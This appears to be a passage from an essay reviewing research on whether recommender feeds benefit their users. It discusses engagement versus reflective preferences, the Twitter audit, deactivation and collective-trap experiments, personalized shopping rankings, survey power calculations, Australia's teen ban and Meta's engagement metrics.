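Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several checks. The operator can ask users after a session how happy they are with the time they spent, and see whether changes that lengthen sessions make the answers worse. It can count how many people open the app on a given day, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest junk food. It can also insert a suggested break, which gives people who were merely hooked a chance to leave, while those who are still interested will carry on. If autoplay increases the viewing of celebrity gossip far more than that of science videos, the gossip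 is probably more moreish. Each check needs users' answers or a judgment about what a design feature does to people, which is some of the evidence that the argument from use was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Is the reflective self the real one?

The interpretation of the example depends on whose value $S$ measures. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences and the impulsive self as an obstacle to them. They adopt this as a perspective, and someone who rejects it can interpret the same numbers differently.

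There is some reason to favor what users want on reflection. When people reflect, they take the whole evening into account. When they have the chance, they act on that judgment by adding break reminders to their feeds or deleting their accounts, and they rarely take similar steps to make themselves scroll more.

But $S$ leaves out the value that items have for the impulsive self in the model, so pleasure in the moment counts for nothing. Suppose we put some of that value back by counting a momentary pleasure worth 0.5 for each extra item. Autoplay's three extra items then lower the user's total by 1.5 instead of 3, which leaves her with 3.5. The original version's total becomes 4.5, so it is still better. Autoplay comes out ahead only if the pleasure is worth more than 1 per item, which is the value of what she gave up. An evaluator can therefore count momentary pleasure and still conclude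 that autoplay made things worse, unless scrolling was the better way to spend the evening.

People's judgments can also be wrong when they reflect on what they watched or plan what to watch, which is a harder problem. Someone who grew up hearing that television is for lazy people may regret an evening of comedy that did her good. Someone who plans to watch only lectures may be motivated more by vanity than by wisdom. Users also differ in what they can resist, as Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate with party guests, some of whom have trouble resisting nuts while others don't. An operator that restricts a tempting feature for everyone will therefore annoy the users who were simply enjoying it.

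The six-part definition of success partly solves this problem, because it requires an evaluator to say whose goal she is using. She can report that autoplay fails by what the user wants on reflection and succeeds by what the user enjoys at the time. The question of which reflects the user's real self matters only when the two verdicts conflict. Someone then still has to choose between them, and the user, after trying both versions for a while, has a better claim to do so than the operator.

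### What Twitter's users said about their feeds

The model shows that use of a system can fail to reflect its value to users, but not how often this happens. Milli, Carroll and colleagues looked for such a mismatch on Twitter (now X) in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023; published in a journal in 2025).

The researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, hiding them from view as it did so. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Users then read the tweets from both sets in one random order. For each tweet, they said what emotions the author expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also said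 whether it expressed hostility towards the author's political opponents and how it made them feel about each side.

The comparison feed came entirely from accounts the user had chosen to follow, so a difference between the feeds reflects the algorithm's effect beyond that choice. Without this comparison, a feed full of angry tweets might only show that the user follows angry people.

The results below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one. A positive number means the algorithm's tweets scored higher than the chronological ones.

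| What users reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The tweets the algorithm selected also expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility towards political opponents and made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side. Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets' content, and the results were in the same direction.

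Platforms test ranking algorithms for their effect on retention, and the researchers assumed that people come back to what makes them feel good. They therefore expected the algorithm's tweets to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

The bottom row of the table gives the argument from use some support. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it, and across all tweets, users said they wanted the algorithm's selection very slightly more. For political tweets, however, they said they wanted it less. The operator would have seen only the overall increase in use, which doesn't reveal that exception.

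The evidence is limited because the participants were younger and more often Democrats than the Twitter users in a national survey, and because they judged each tweet in a questionnaire when they would normally have scrolled past many of them. People can also want to see more of something without being better off for seeing it.

### What happens when the feed follows people's answers

If engagement is a flawed guide, an operator could rank posts by users' stated preferences instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated. They scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the algorithm's, and it made readers happier.

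The drawback, however, was that almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets that attacked the other side stayed about the same, and readers saw fewer tweets from political opponents. The people asked had time to think, so this result is hard to attribute to impulse. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may partly be a deliberate preference. Anyone who treats reflective preferences as the real ones has to accept this one too or explain why it is an exception.

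It may be possible to reduce hostility without showing readers more tweets from their own side. The simulation drew from only 20 tweets, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so it may have had few civil tweets from the other side. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility towards political opponents, much of the hostility disappeared and readers did not see more from their own side.

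*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) reports a more reassuring result from young adults who arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds contained about as many posts from across the political spectrum as a feed that maximized engagement. That may be partly because 30% of those interviewed were political independents, who have no opposing party to avoid. But what participants said they wanted differed so much from what they engaged with that their own feeds resembled the engagement-maximizing feed even less than randomly shuffled ones did.

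### X since the audit

The audit's numbers describe Twitter's algorithm of early 2023, which is no longer in use. Li and Gao note that the company has since cut the weight of a predicted reply by more than half. People often reply out of anger, so this cut alone should have lowered the scores of angry posts. But the company also made other changes. *A Code-Level Audit of X* describes how it rebuilt the feed in 2025 and added labels from its language model Grok, which can remove posts or change their scores. The 2023 code also multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, but this boost is no longer applied.

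Later evidence about X is mixed. In *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) followed 243 users in late 2023 and gave each of them one week with only the algorithmic feed and one with only the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed showed them less news, but from sources that were less extreme and agreed less with their politics. This doesn't contradict Milli and colleagues, who measured the tone of tweets rather than the leanings of news outlets, because a furious tweet can link to a moderate newspaper. Users' opinions of the platform hardly changed, even though what they saw changed considerably.

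A study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in August 2026 addresses the question of value more directly. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports that the study covered 715 American users and found that replies raised the visibility of posts that made people angry, especially among Democrats. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), adds that the researchers, from Stanford and elsewhere, collected people's feeds and surveyed their personal values. X's algorithm tended to show people posts that clashed with those values. Users rarely reacted as strongly to anything else, and their outraged replies led the algorithm to show them more of these posts. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the company had since cut such recommendations by a factor of about ten. If so, the company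 also seems to have decided that those replies were a poor guide to what people wanted.

Gauthier and colleagues found a different problem, which affects even deliberate choices. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned users of X to the chronological or the algorithmic feed for about seven weeks. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations among people who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed, but their wellbeing did not change significantly. They also began following more accounts of conservative political activists. People who moved in the opposite direction kept following the same accounts.

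Following an account is among the most deliberate things people do on social media, and Milli and colleagues used it as their baseline for what people had chosen. They acknowledge that if the algorithm influences whom people follow, the baseline already reflects some of that influence. The second premise is that people choose what they value, but in this case the system would have helped determine what they chose, and the operator would then read the new choices as evidence that it had understood them. Researchers face a similar circularity. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that they infer a user's politics from the same behaviour that the platform uses to personalize her feed.

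### Users who steer the algorithm

Both the argument and Kleinberg's model treat a click or a longer session as a reaction to what the system offers. But many users know that the system tracks their behavior, and they change what they do as a result. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes a listener who skips a "guilty pleasure" song because she fears that the service will play too many songs like it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) reports that TikTok users adjust whom they follow and what they share to make their feeds match their identities. It also summarizes a model by Haupt and colleagues in which new users choose their first items partly to show the system what kind of person they are.

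If such users can train the algorithm to give them what they want on reflection, their feeds may end up serving them. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes what that would take. As in Kleinberg's model, the user has two selves, but here the reflective self decides whether to play each item and the impulsive self decides how long to continue. The algorithm's only objective is to keep her listening.

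One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while she works. She is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. Suppose that so many other listeners want the singer that the service plays those songs by default. She can change this only by refusing them, which tells the service what kind of listener she is but costs her a song she would have enjoyed. Whether the refusal is worth it depends on how far ahead she looks. If calm music is worth $r_b$ to her and the singer $r_a$, she will refuse only if her horizon $\tau$, roughly the number of future recommendations she takes into account, satisfies

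$$\tau > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

If a listener really wants calm music and values it at 10, but values a distracting singer at 8, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead to skip the singer's songs. If she values the singer at 9, she has to look more than ten ahead. The closer the two values are, the more patience she needs. A listener with less patience plays every distracting song, and the service keeps recommending them.

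The patient listener skips songs she likes, and the impatient one plays songs she would rather not hear. An operator that inferred their tastes from what they played would misjudge both.

Shirali finds that a small button can help. Suppose that pressing it costs the listener some effort $c$ and tells the service that she isn't interested. If she listens for $\ell_a$ on average when she plays the singer and $\ell_b$ when she plays calm music, the condition becomes

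$$\tau > \frac{r_b - \left(r_a \ell_b/\ell_a - c\right)}{r_b - r_a}$$

Suppose the values are again 10 and 8, the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort. The threshold then drops from 5 to 3.5. The button lets her tell the service what she wants without giving up every song by the singer. It works because pressing it takes some effort, so people don't do it absent-mindedly. This gives operators a reason to trust a tap on "not interested" more than a long session, although Shirali assumes that the algorithm already has an accurate model of users' strategies, and a real one has to learn them.

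Some people steer algorithms to benefit others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey in which 32 of 100 users said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds. Readers on TikTok, for example, have organized to promote authors from marginalized groups whose books they believe the algorithm suppresses.

Fedorova and colleagues show why this can work. Recommenders predict one person's taste from the behaviour of similar people, and a system with limited data learns the strongest patterns first. It may therefore miss a minority's taste altogether and recommend popular books to people who want something else. If enough mainstream readers act as though they like a niche book more than they do, the pattern becomes strong enough for the system to learn. If they exaggerate too much, the system starts to treat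 them as fans of the niche book, and their own recommendations get worse.

Researchers used records from the book site Goodreads to simulate a campaign to help readers with niche tastes. They altered the data so that 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books also showed an interest in ten little-known authors, then trained a recommender on it. The readers with niche tastes got better recommendations, and overall accuracy hardly changed.

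Readers in such a campaign are protesting against the algorithm, and their clicks overstate their interest in the books. But Fedorova and colleagues prove that an effective campaign also benefits a platform that judges itself by engagement, because it adds interactions. The operator's figures would therefore suggest that readers liked the service more, even though they had organized to correct it.

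## Whether users are better off with the system

Whether users are better off with a system depends on what it is compared with, so an evaluator has to choose the alternative first. The listener with autoplay slept less than she would have without it, but more than she would have with no music at all.

### Choosing the alternative

Suppose an app sends a user to a popular restaurant across town. In this invented example, she values the meal at 10, but the time, petrol and annoyance of the trip take away 7, leaving a net value of 3. A café around the corner would have given her a meal worth 6 and a trip that took away only 1, for a net value of 5. The app left her better off than if she had stayed at home, but worse off than if she had gone to the café.

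In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) turn these two comparisons into rules for when a recommender should make a suggestion. Under the first rule, it suggests an outing only if the user will probably be better off going than not going. Under the second, it does so only if her expected regret is small, where regret is the net value of her best available option minus that of the recommended one. The restaurant satisfies the first rule, but its regret of 5 − 3 = 2 could be too large for the second.

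The second rule is demanding because people don't always find their best option. If the user didn't know about the café and would have gone somewhere worth only 1, the app left her better off. Uğurel and Yabe tested their rules on simulated travellers, for whom they could calculate the result of every option.

For a social media platform, three alternatives matter most.

| Alternative | What the comparison can tell us | Typical evidence |
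|---|---|---|
| The same platform with a different ranking | Whether the ranking helps its users | A/B tests and holdouts |
| One user leaves and everyone else stays | Whether she would gain by quitting | Experiments that pay individuals to leave |
| Everyone leaves together | Whether users gain from the platform's existence | Group-wide deactivation, or a ban that people obey |

A platform can pass one of these tests and fail another. Its ranking may be better than a chronological feed even if its users would prefer that the platform had never existed.

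### Satisfaction, wellbeing and willingness to pay

An evaluator also needs a way to measure welfare, and the three usual measures can give conflicting results. Satisfaction is a user's opinion of the product. Wellbeing is how she feels, or how her life is going, and researchers can ask about it without mentioning the product. Willingness to pay is the most money she would give up to have the product. Researchers often measure willingness to accept instead, which is the smallest payment she would take to go without it.

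A commuter may be very satisfied with a train app because it is always accurate, although it has no noticeable effect on her happiness. Someone else may give a social network two stars, feel slightly worse for using it and still demand $50 to give it up for a month, because her friends arrange everything there. Another drawback of measuring value in money is that the amounts depend on what people can afford, so a wealthy listener might pay $50 for a service that a student enjoys just as much but would pay only $5 for.

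### Paying people to leave Facebook and Instagram

The largest experiment on leaving social media took place before the 2020 American presidential election. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who had each been spending at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a randomly chosen 27% of each group $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest, the control group, received $25 for staying off for only the first week. The experiment therefore measured the effect of five more weeks away.

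Before and after, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, on a scale from "never" to "all of the time". Allcott and colleagues combined the answers into one index of emotional state.

On a typical day in the last five weeks, 15–20% of the six-week group still used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. Allcott and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the effect of the offer by the amount that it reduced use. For Facebook, the offer reduced use by 87% and the corrected effect was an improvement of 0.060 standard deviations in the index, so the uncorrected improvement must have been about 0.052.

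| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state (standard deviations) | 0.060 | 0.041 |
| Improvement in happiness alone | 0.064 | 0.044 |
| Improvement in anxiety alone | 0.028 | 0.024 |
| Reduction in time on the platform (minutes a day) | 37 | 20 |
| Reduction in time on all phone apps (minutes a day) | 9 | No clear change |

People felt better without either platform, but only slightly. Going without Facebook would move a typical user from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by 0.27 standard deviations on average, more than four times the Facebook effect. The Instagram result is less certain. The researchers examined 61 outcomes in the wider project, most of them political, and with so many tests some will look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected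 for this, the Facebook result still met the standard they had set in advance, but the Instagram result did not.

People in this experiment mostly replaced Facebook and Instagram with other apps. Those who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on their phones, and those who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it there. The results are therefore weak evidence about what would happen if someone replaced Instagram with sleep or seeing friends.

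Very few of the people invited took part. Meta put invitations at the top of 10.6 million Facebook users' feeds. About 6% clicked, and about 6% of those agreed to deactivate for $25 a week and completed the enrolment survey. After further dropouts, the final sample was about 0.2% of those invited, and for Instagram it was 0.6%. Allcott and colleagues weighted the results to match the platforms' regular users by race, education, party and amount of use, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits. Anyone who wanted more than $25 a week was left out. Some of these people may depend on Facebook for company and would have felt worse without it, while others may be the ones it harms most, so we can't tell which way their absence shifts the result.

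Seven earlier experiments, with far fewer participants, found an average improvement of 0.11 standard deviations. The new estimates are smaller and much more precise, but they come from five weeks in a tense election season, when the control groups' mood was getting worse. The benefit was not significantly larger for people who were more active in politics, which is some reason to think it did not come only from avoiding election news.

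### When people would pay for everyone to leave

In that experiment, each participant left while almost all of her friends stayed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students about both leaving alone and leaving together. Their main sample had 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

First, the researchers found the smallest payment that each user would accept to deactivate her account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They gave her a reason to answer honestly. A computer would draw an offer at random, and if it was at least as high as her stated minimum, she would deactivate her account and receive the full offer. Suppose her true minimum was $50 but she claimed it was $80. If the computer drew $60, she would miss a deal worth taking. If she understated her minimum, she might have to deactivate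 for less than $50.

Next, the students considered a larger study that would ask all participating students at their university to deactivate, and again said how much they would need to be paid to leave. Finally, they chose between keeping things as they were and having every participating student's account deactivated, including their own. Students who preferred the mass deactivation then showed how much money they would give up to get it.

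| Average value of four weeks' access | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| While other students stay | $55 | $47 |
| After other students have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Compared with everyone leaving together | −$24 | −$6 |

The average TikTok user would have had to be paid $55 to leave the platform on their own, but would have paid $24 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they would prefer did not exist. The results for Instagram were more balanced. The median Instagram user valued the platform's presence on campus at $10, compared with minus $10 for TikTok.

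Economists usually measure what consumers gain from a product by consumer surplus, which is what the product is worth to them minus what they pay. For someone deciding alone, what it is worth depends on how she would feel as the only person without it. Let $X$ be the share of other people who use the product, $u(1,X)$ her welfare if she uses it too, and $u(0,X)$ her welfare if she does not. We can set her welfare in a world without the product at zero. For a free product, the two ways of measuring her gain are

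$$\text{individual surplus} = u(1,X) - u(0,X)$$

$$\text{product market surplus} = u(1,X) - u(0,0) = u(1,X)$$

Individual surplus and product market surplus are the same if $u(0,X) = 0$, meaning that other people's use doesn't affect a user who stays out. TikTok users had an average individual surplus of 55 and an average product market surplus of −24, so $u(0,X)$ must average −24 − 55 = −79. If we treat the students who were asked to leave as having left, we can use these averages to describe a typical user as follows.

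| | Other students use TikTok | Other students have left |
|---|---|---|
| She uses TikTok | −$24 | $39 |
| She does not | −$79 | $0 |

Each student is better off using TikTok whatever the others do, by $55 if the others stay and by $39 if they leave. So they all use it, and each ends up $24 worse off than if nobody did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. An agreement to quit might not last, because each student would prefer to keep TikTok while most of the others left.

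Compared with a campus without TikTok, 1,000 such users lost $24,000 over four weeks, even though their individual surplus adds up to a gain of $55,000. Students who didn't use TikTok lost even more, since they would have paid an average of $65 each for the others to leave. Individual surplus can also rise when nobody gains. If a new feature made outsiders feel more excluded and lowered $u(0,X)$ from −79 to −99, the average user would demand $75 to leave instead of $55. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to build such features, and mention the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone.

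The previous section's argument from use was weaker because people may keep scrolling on impulse. Here, even a user with perfect self-control can be trapped. The students described both problems. Among Instagram users who said they would rather live in a world without it, 76% attributed their continued use to fear of missing out and 11% to addiction. For TikTok, the figures were 40% and 33%.

### How far to trust the trap

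The amounts above are hard to apply to all students, let alone all users. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and many of those who refused may have valued the platforms more. But 39% of the Instagram users who refused still said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed to take part.

The mass deactivation never happened either, because it required two-thirds of the students at a university to join and too few did at every university. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance that enough students would join at 45% on average. Those who thought it more likely did not value Instagram's presence on campus more than other participants did.

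Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with map apps, which nobody feels left out for not using, to test whether the students simply disliked technology companies or the sight of people on their phones. Students valued the maps less when the choice was about everybody's access, so general dislike may explain part of the drop for Instagram. But the value of the maps stayed well above zero and fell significantly less than Instagram's.

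The trap's existence is better established than the exact share of users in it. When the researchers asked users whether they would hypothetically prefer a world without the platform, only 33% of TikTok users said yes, although 60% had been willing to pay for a campus-wide break. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it, while 46% had been willing to pay for the break. Leaving a platform for four weeks with one's classmates is different from abolishing it permanently, so an evaluator should not use support for one to estimate support for the other.

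Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when whole campuses gained access at about the same time. Allcott and colleagues report that students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, about 40% more than the improvement among people who left Facebook individually in 2020. We would expect a larger effect when whole campuses join if a platform also hurts people who stay off it. But the comparison doesn't prove this, because Facebook had no news feed when it reached the colleges, and college students may react differently from other adults.

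If the trap is real, advice to quit will help few people. In the policy brief *Product market traps in social media* (2026), Bursztyn and colleagues discuss taxes on use, restrictions for children and ways for users to coordinate. They think their results most strongly support regulating design features that make life harder for people who don't use the platforms.

### What shoppers gain from personalized rankings

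Evidence from online shops is more favourable. In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Donnelly and colleagues used a large randomized experiment in which a retailer showed some customers a ranking tailored to them and others a single list of bestsellers. Those who saw the tailored ranking searched more and bought more.

More purchases could mean that the retailer had steered people towards the products that earned it the most. The researchers therefore built a model of how customers search and used it to infer what the ranking was optimizing for. They found that the ranking gave some weight to profit but still increased consumer surplus substantially. Uğurel and Yabe, who discuss the same experiment, say the gains were uneven across customers.

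An invented example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose a bestseller list would lead a customer to a sofa worth $20 more to her than its price. A ranking built only for her would lead her to one worth $60 more than its price, while the retailer's profit-tilted ranking leads her to one worth $45 more. She gains $25 compared with the bestseller list and loses $15 compared with the ranking built only for her. An evaluator who reported only one of these numbers could make the retailer look more or less generous than it is.

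*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair that compared personalized rankings with bestseller lists over two years, with 9 million consumers. People who saw personalized rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same product category. The fall in returns is especially good evidence of a benefit, because customers decided whether to keep a product after seeing it at home. Smaller sellers also gained, since their products appeared near the top of the page more often.

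Korganbekova and Zuber also put a dollar value on good personalization. They retrained the software at Wayfair, where Zuber worked, on the kind of incomplete data it would have if a browser erased people's histories after seven days without a visit, then simulated how customers would shop. Consumer welfare fell from $25 to $18. This estimate depends on a model in which people know what they like and buy accordingly, while the figures for returns and repeat purchases come directly from the experiment.

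These results don't conflict with the evidence from TikTok. Both shopping experiments compared a ranking with a cruder one in the same shop, so they can't show whether people would be better off buying less furniture. We also have less reason to expect a trap here, because someone who doesn't shop at Wayfair loses little when her neighbour finds good dining chairs there. That means $u(0,X)$ is close to zero and ordinary consumer surplus is a reasonable measure.

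### Why ranking changes barely register in wellbeing surveys

Social media companies have tested whether changes to a ranking affect wellbeing, and have usually detected no effect. Cunningham and colleagues report that such changes typically move broad measures, such as wellbeing or political polarization, by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Effects this small are unsurprising, since leaving Facebook altogether for five weeks improves emotional state by only 0.060 standard deviations. A new ranking that achieved half as much would improve it by 0.030. Health, work and family affect people's survey answers far more, and users who dislike a new feed can spend some of their time elsewhere.

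Small effects require very large experiments. Suppose an operator compares two equal groups, wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ standard deviations, and uses the customary 5% significance level. The number of survey answers it needs from each group is about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

| True difference | Answers needed from each group |
|---|---|
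| 0.20 | About 390 |
| 0.05 | About 6,300 |
| 0.02 | About 39,000 |
| 0.01 | About 157,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many survey answers. If only one user in ten responds, the operator has to invite more than three million people to detect a difference of 0.01. Researchers need fewer people if they also know how each person felt beforehand, but even then, mostly only the largest platforms can run studies of this size.

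A survey that finds no significant effect may therefore be too small to detect one. The range of effects that fit the data is more informative than whether the result is significant. If that range is −0.10 to +0.10, the ranking could be doing as much harm as Facebook appears to do, or more. If it is −0.01 to +0.01, a large average effect is unlikely.

Even a precisely measured average effect near zero is consistent with harm to some users. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to evaluate several months of ranking changes meant to encourage "meaningful social interaction". It found no difference in general wellbeing between users who got the changes and a holdout group who didn't. If each group had 50,000 people, the survey could reliably detect an average difference of about 0.018 standard deviations. But suppose the changes made 2% of users worse off by half a standard deviation, which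 is a serious harm, and didn't affect the rest. The average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, and Facebook would probably have missed it.

An A/B test on users also misses effects that reach both groups, as it did with artists' income in the music service. If a ranking rewards outrage and publishers respond by writing angrier headlines, people in the holdout see those headlines too. Fear of missing out can also affect both groups, because a user with a gentler feed still has friends on the ordinary one. Cunningham and colleagues warn against reading null results as proof that platforms don't affect wellbeing, partly because publishers respond to ranking.

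### The wording of the question and the people it reaches

Researchers detect more effects on users when they ask narrower questions. When Instagram tried hiding the number of likes on posts, reports of unfavourable comparison with other people fell by 2%, but general wellbeing did not measurably change. Staff from one platform told Cunningham and colleagues that it is possible to reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but quite difficult to raise general wellbeing. A large change to Facebook's ranking in 2018 raised the number of people who chose the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%.

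A survey's wording can decide its result. According to Cunningham and colleagues, people often answer differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. A user may also like a post that she doesn't consider good for the world. In the Facebook experiment, leaving had a clear effect on happiness but not on anxiety, so a survey about anxiety alone would have found no significant benefit.

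Whoever writes the questions has some influence over the answer. Cunningham and colleagues note that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial change. Allcott and colleagues limited their own discretion by registering their outcomes and methods before the final survey began. Several of them worked for Meta, but the independent academics made the final decisions about the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

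The most striking result came from an analysis that the researchers had not registered in advance. Among women aged 18 to 24, leaving Instagram improved emotional state by 0.111 standard deviations, nearly three times the average for all users. No other combination of age and sex showed a significant effect. The result fits a widespread worry about Instagram and young women, but dividing a sample in enough ways will produce a group that stands out by chance, and the differences between the four groups narrowly missed significance. The result justifies a new experiment on young women, with the hypothesis stated beforehand.

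Several platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that reactions to a ranking change often vary a great deal by country, age or amount of use, while others had found such differences to be rare. Sometimes there is an obvious reason to look for them, as with diet videos, which may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. If an operator already knows which users are at risk, it can survey them directly, with far fewer answers. By the formula above, detecting a harm of half a standard deviation takes only about 63 answers from each group when everyone surveyed is vulnerable, compared with 157,000 when only one user in fifty is.

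### Australia's ban for under-16s

A ban could in principle show what happens when a whole group leaves together. Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Companies that fail to do so can be fined up to A$54.6 million (Nowak, 2026, *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*).

Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, designed its first evaluation of the under-16 social media ban with Stanford University's Social Media Lab. *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares surveys from just before the ban with surveys from March and April 2026. The share of children with accounts fell from 52% to 42%, but about eight in ten were still using social media, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026). CADE's *eSafety finds early decline in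 under-16 social media account ownership* reports that 65.4% of children said the measures had not affected them.

Social media could affect children's wellbeing even if surveys find no change after Australia's ban, because most children never left. Suppose that losing an account improves a child's wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, close to the estimate for young women who left Instagram. If one child in ten loses an account, the average improves by 0.01 standard deviations, far too little for a survey of ordinary size to detect. The ban also began everywhere at once, so there is no randomly chosen group of Australian children without it to compare against, and a change between December and March could come from the season or the school year.

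A separate study of 408 adolescents included some who were too old to be covered by the ban, which gave it a rough comparison group. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports that daily use stayed level among those aged 12 and 13, fell slightly at 14 and 15, and rose among those over 16. The ban may therefore have prevented some growth in use, although older teenagers might have increased their use anyway. More than 85% of the under-16s were still on restricted platforms, some through fake accounts or the accounts of friends and family. The researchers say the full effects may take years to appear. Until many more children stop using the platforms, the surveys can measure how well the ban is working but not what a childhood without social media would be like.

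## What operators count as success, and whether the long run favours users

Operators usually judge a ranking change by clicks, sessions, active users and revenue rather than by users' wellbeing, partly because wellbeing surveys rarely detect a difference. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which an operator can pursue a measure like clicks or revenue.

| Level | What the measure decides | Typical measures | Usual period |
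|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | Which items a user sees first | Predicted clicks, predicted quality | One visit |
| Launch criterion | Whether to launch a change | Difference in clicks, views or quality in an A/B test | 1–2 weeks |
| Team goal | Whether a team's changes have worked | Difference in views, daily users or quality from a holdout | 6–12 months |
| Company goal | How the whole company is doing | Daily users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts | A quarter or a year |

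The claim that a platform "maximizes engagement" could mean any of these. A company can truthfully deny that time spent is one of its goals even if its ranking score rewards predicted watch time.

A measure that is harmless in ranking can mislead when an operator uses it to choose which changes to launch. Predicted clicks are useful in a ranking score, where other terms can outweigh them. But if the operator also judges changes by clicks, it will keep every change that produces more of them, including changes that favour misleading headlines. YouTube maximized clicks until 2012, when it switched to a combination of clicks and watch time. It reported that clicks fell at first but that retention rose in the long run.

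Revenue is a normal goal for a company, but as a launch criterion it would have approved the Bing bug. Daily active users are also a sensible company goal, but they respond too slowly for most launch tests. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. On social media, according to these experts, a ranking change's effect on daily users can take about a month to reach half its eventual size. If the effect grows along a smooth exponential curve, the share of it that a test can detect after $t$ days is

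$$1 - 2^{-t/30}$$

That is 15% after one week and 28% after two. If a change will eventually reduce the operator's daily users by 0.4%, the loss after a week would be only 0.06%, which a team could easily miss or dismiss.

A company that aims to lower the share of views going to rule-breaking posts can meet its goal without reducing the number of those views. Suppose such posts get 1 million of a platform's 100 million daily views. If the platform grows to 125 million daily views and the posts still get 1 million, their share falls from 1% to 0.8%. A quality term in the ranking score doesn't have this problem, because it is only used to compare posts with each other.

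### Meta's report to its investors

In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), the company's finance chief, Susan Li, described its largest single improvement yet to the ranking of Reels, Instagram's short videos. The new system uses more of each user's history to predict what they will like. It raised Instagram sessions by 0.15%. If each of Instagram's two billion daily users opened the app only once a day, the increase would be three million sessions a day.

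Li told investors that Meta's revenue depends mainly on how engaging its products are and how well it makes money from that engagement. By this standard the new ranking was a success. Time spent on Instagram also grew by at least 10% in a year, which Li attributed largely to better recommendations, and Meta showed 14% more advertisements across its apps. A year earlier, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had credited better recommendations with a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 6% rise on Instagram, according to Axios' *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat as Zuckerberg predicts "superintelligence"* (2025).

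The figures are not directly comparable. A rise of 0.15% is so small that Meta presumably measured it in an experiment, which would isolate the effect of the new ranking. The yearly growth in time spent also reflects new users and everything else that changed during the year.

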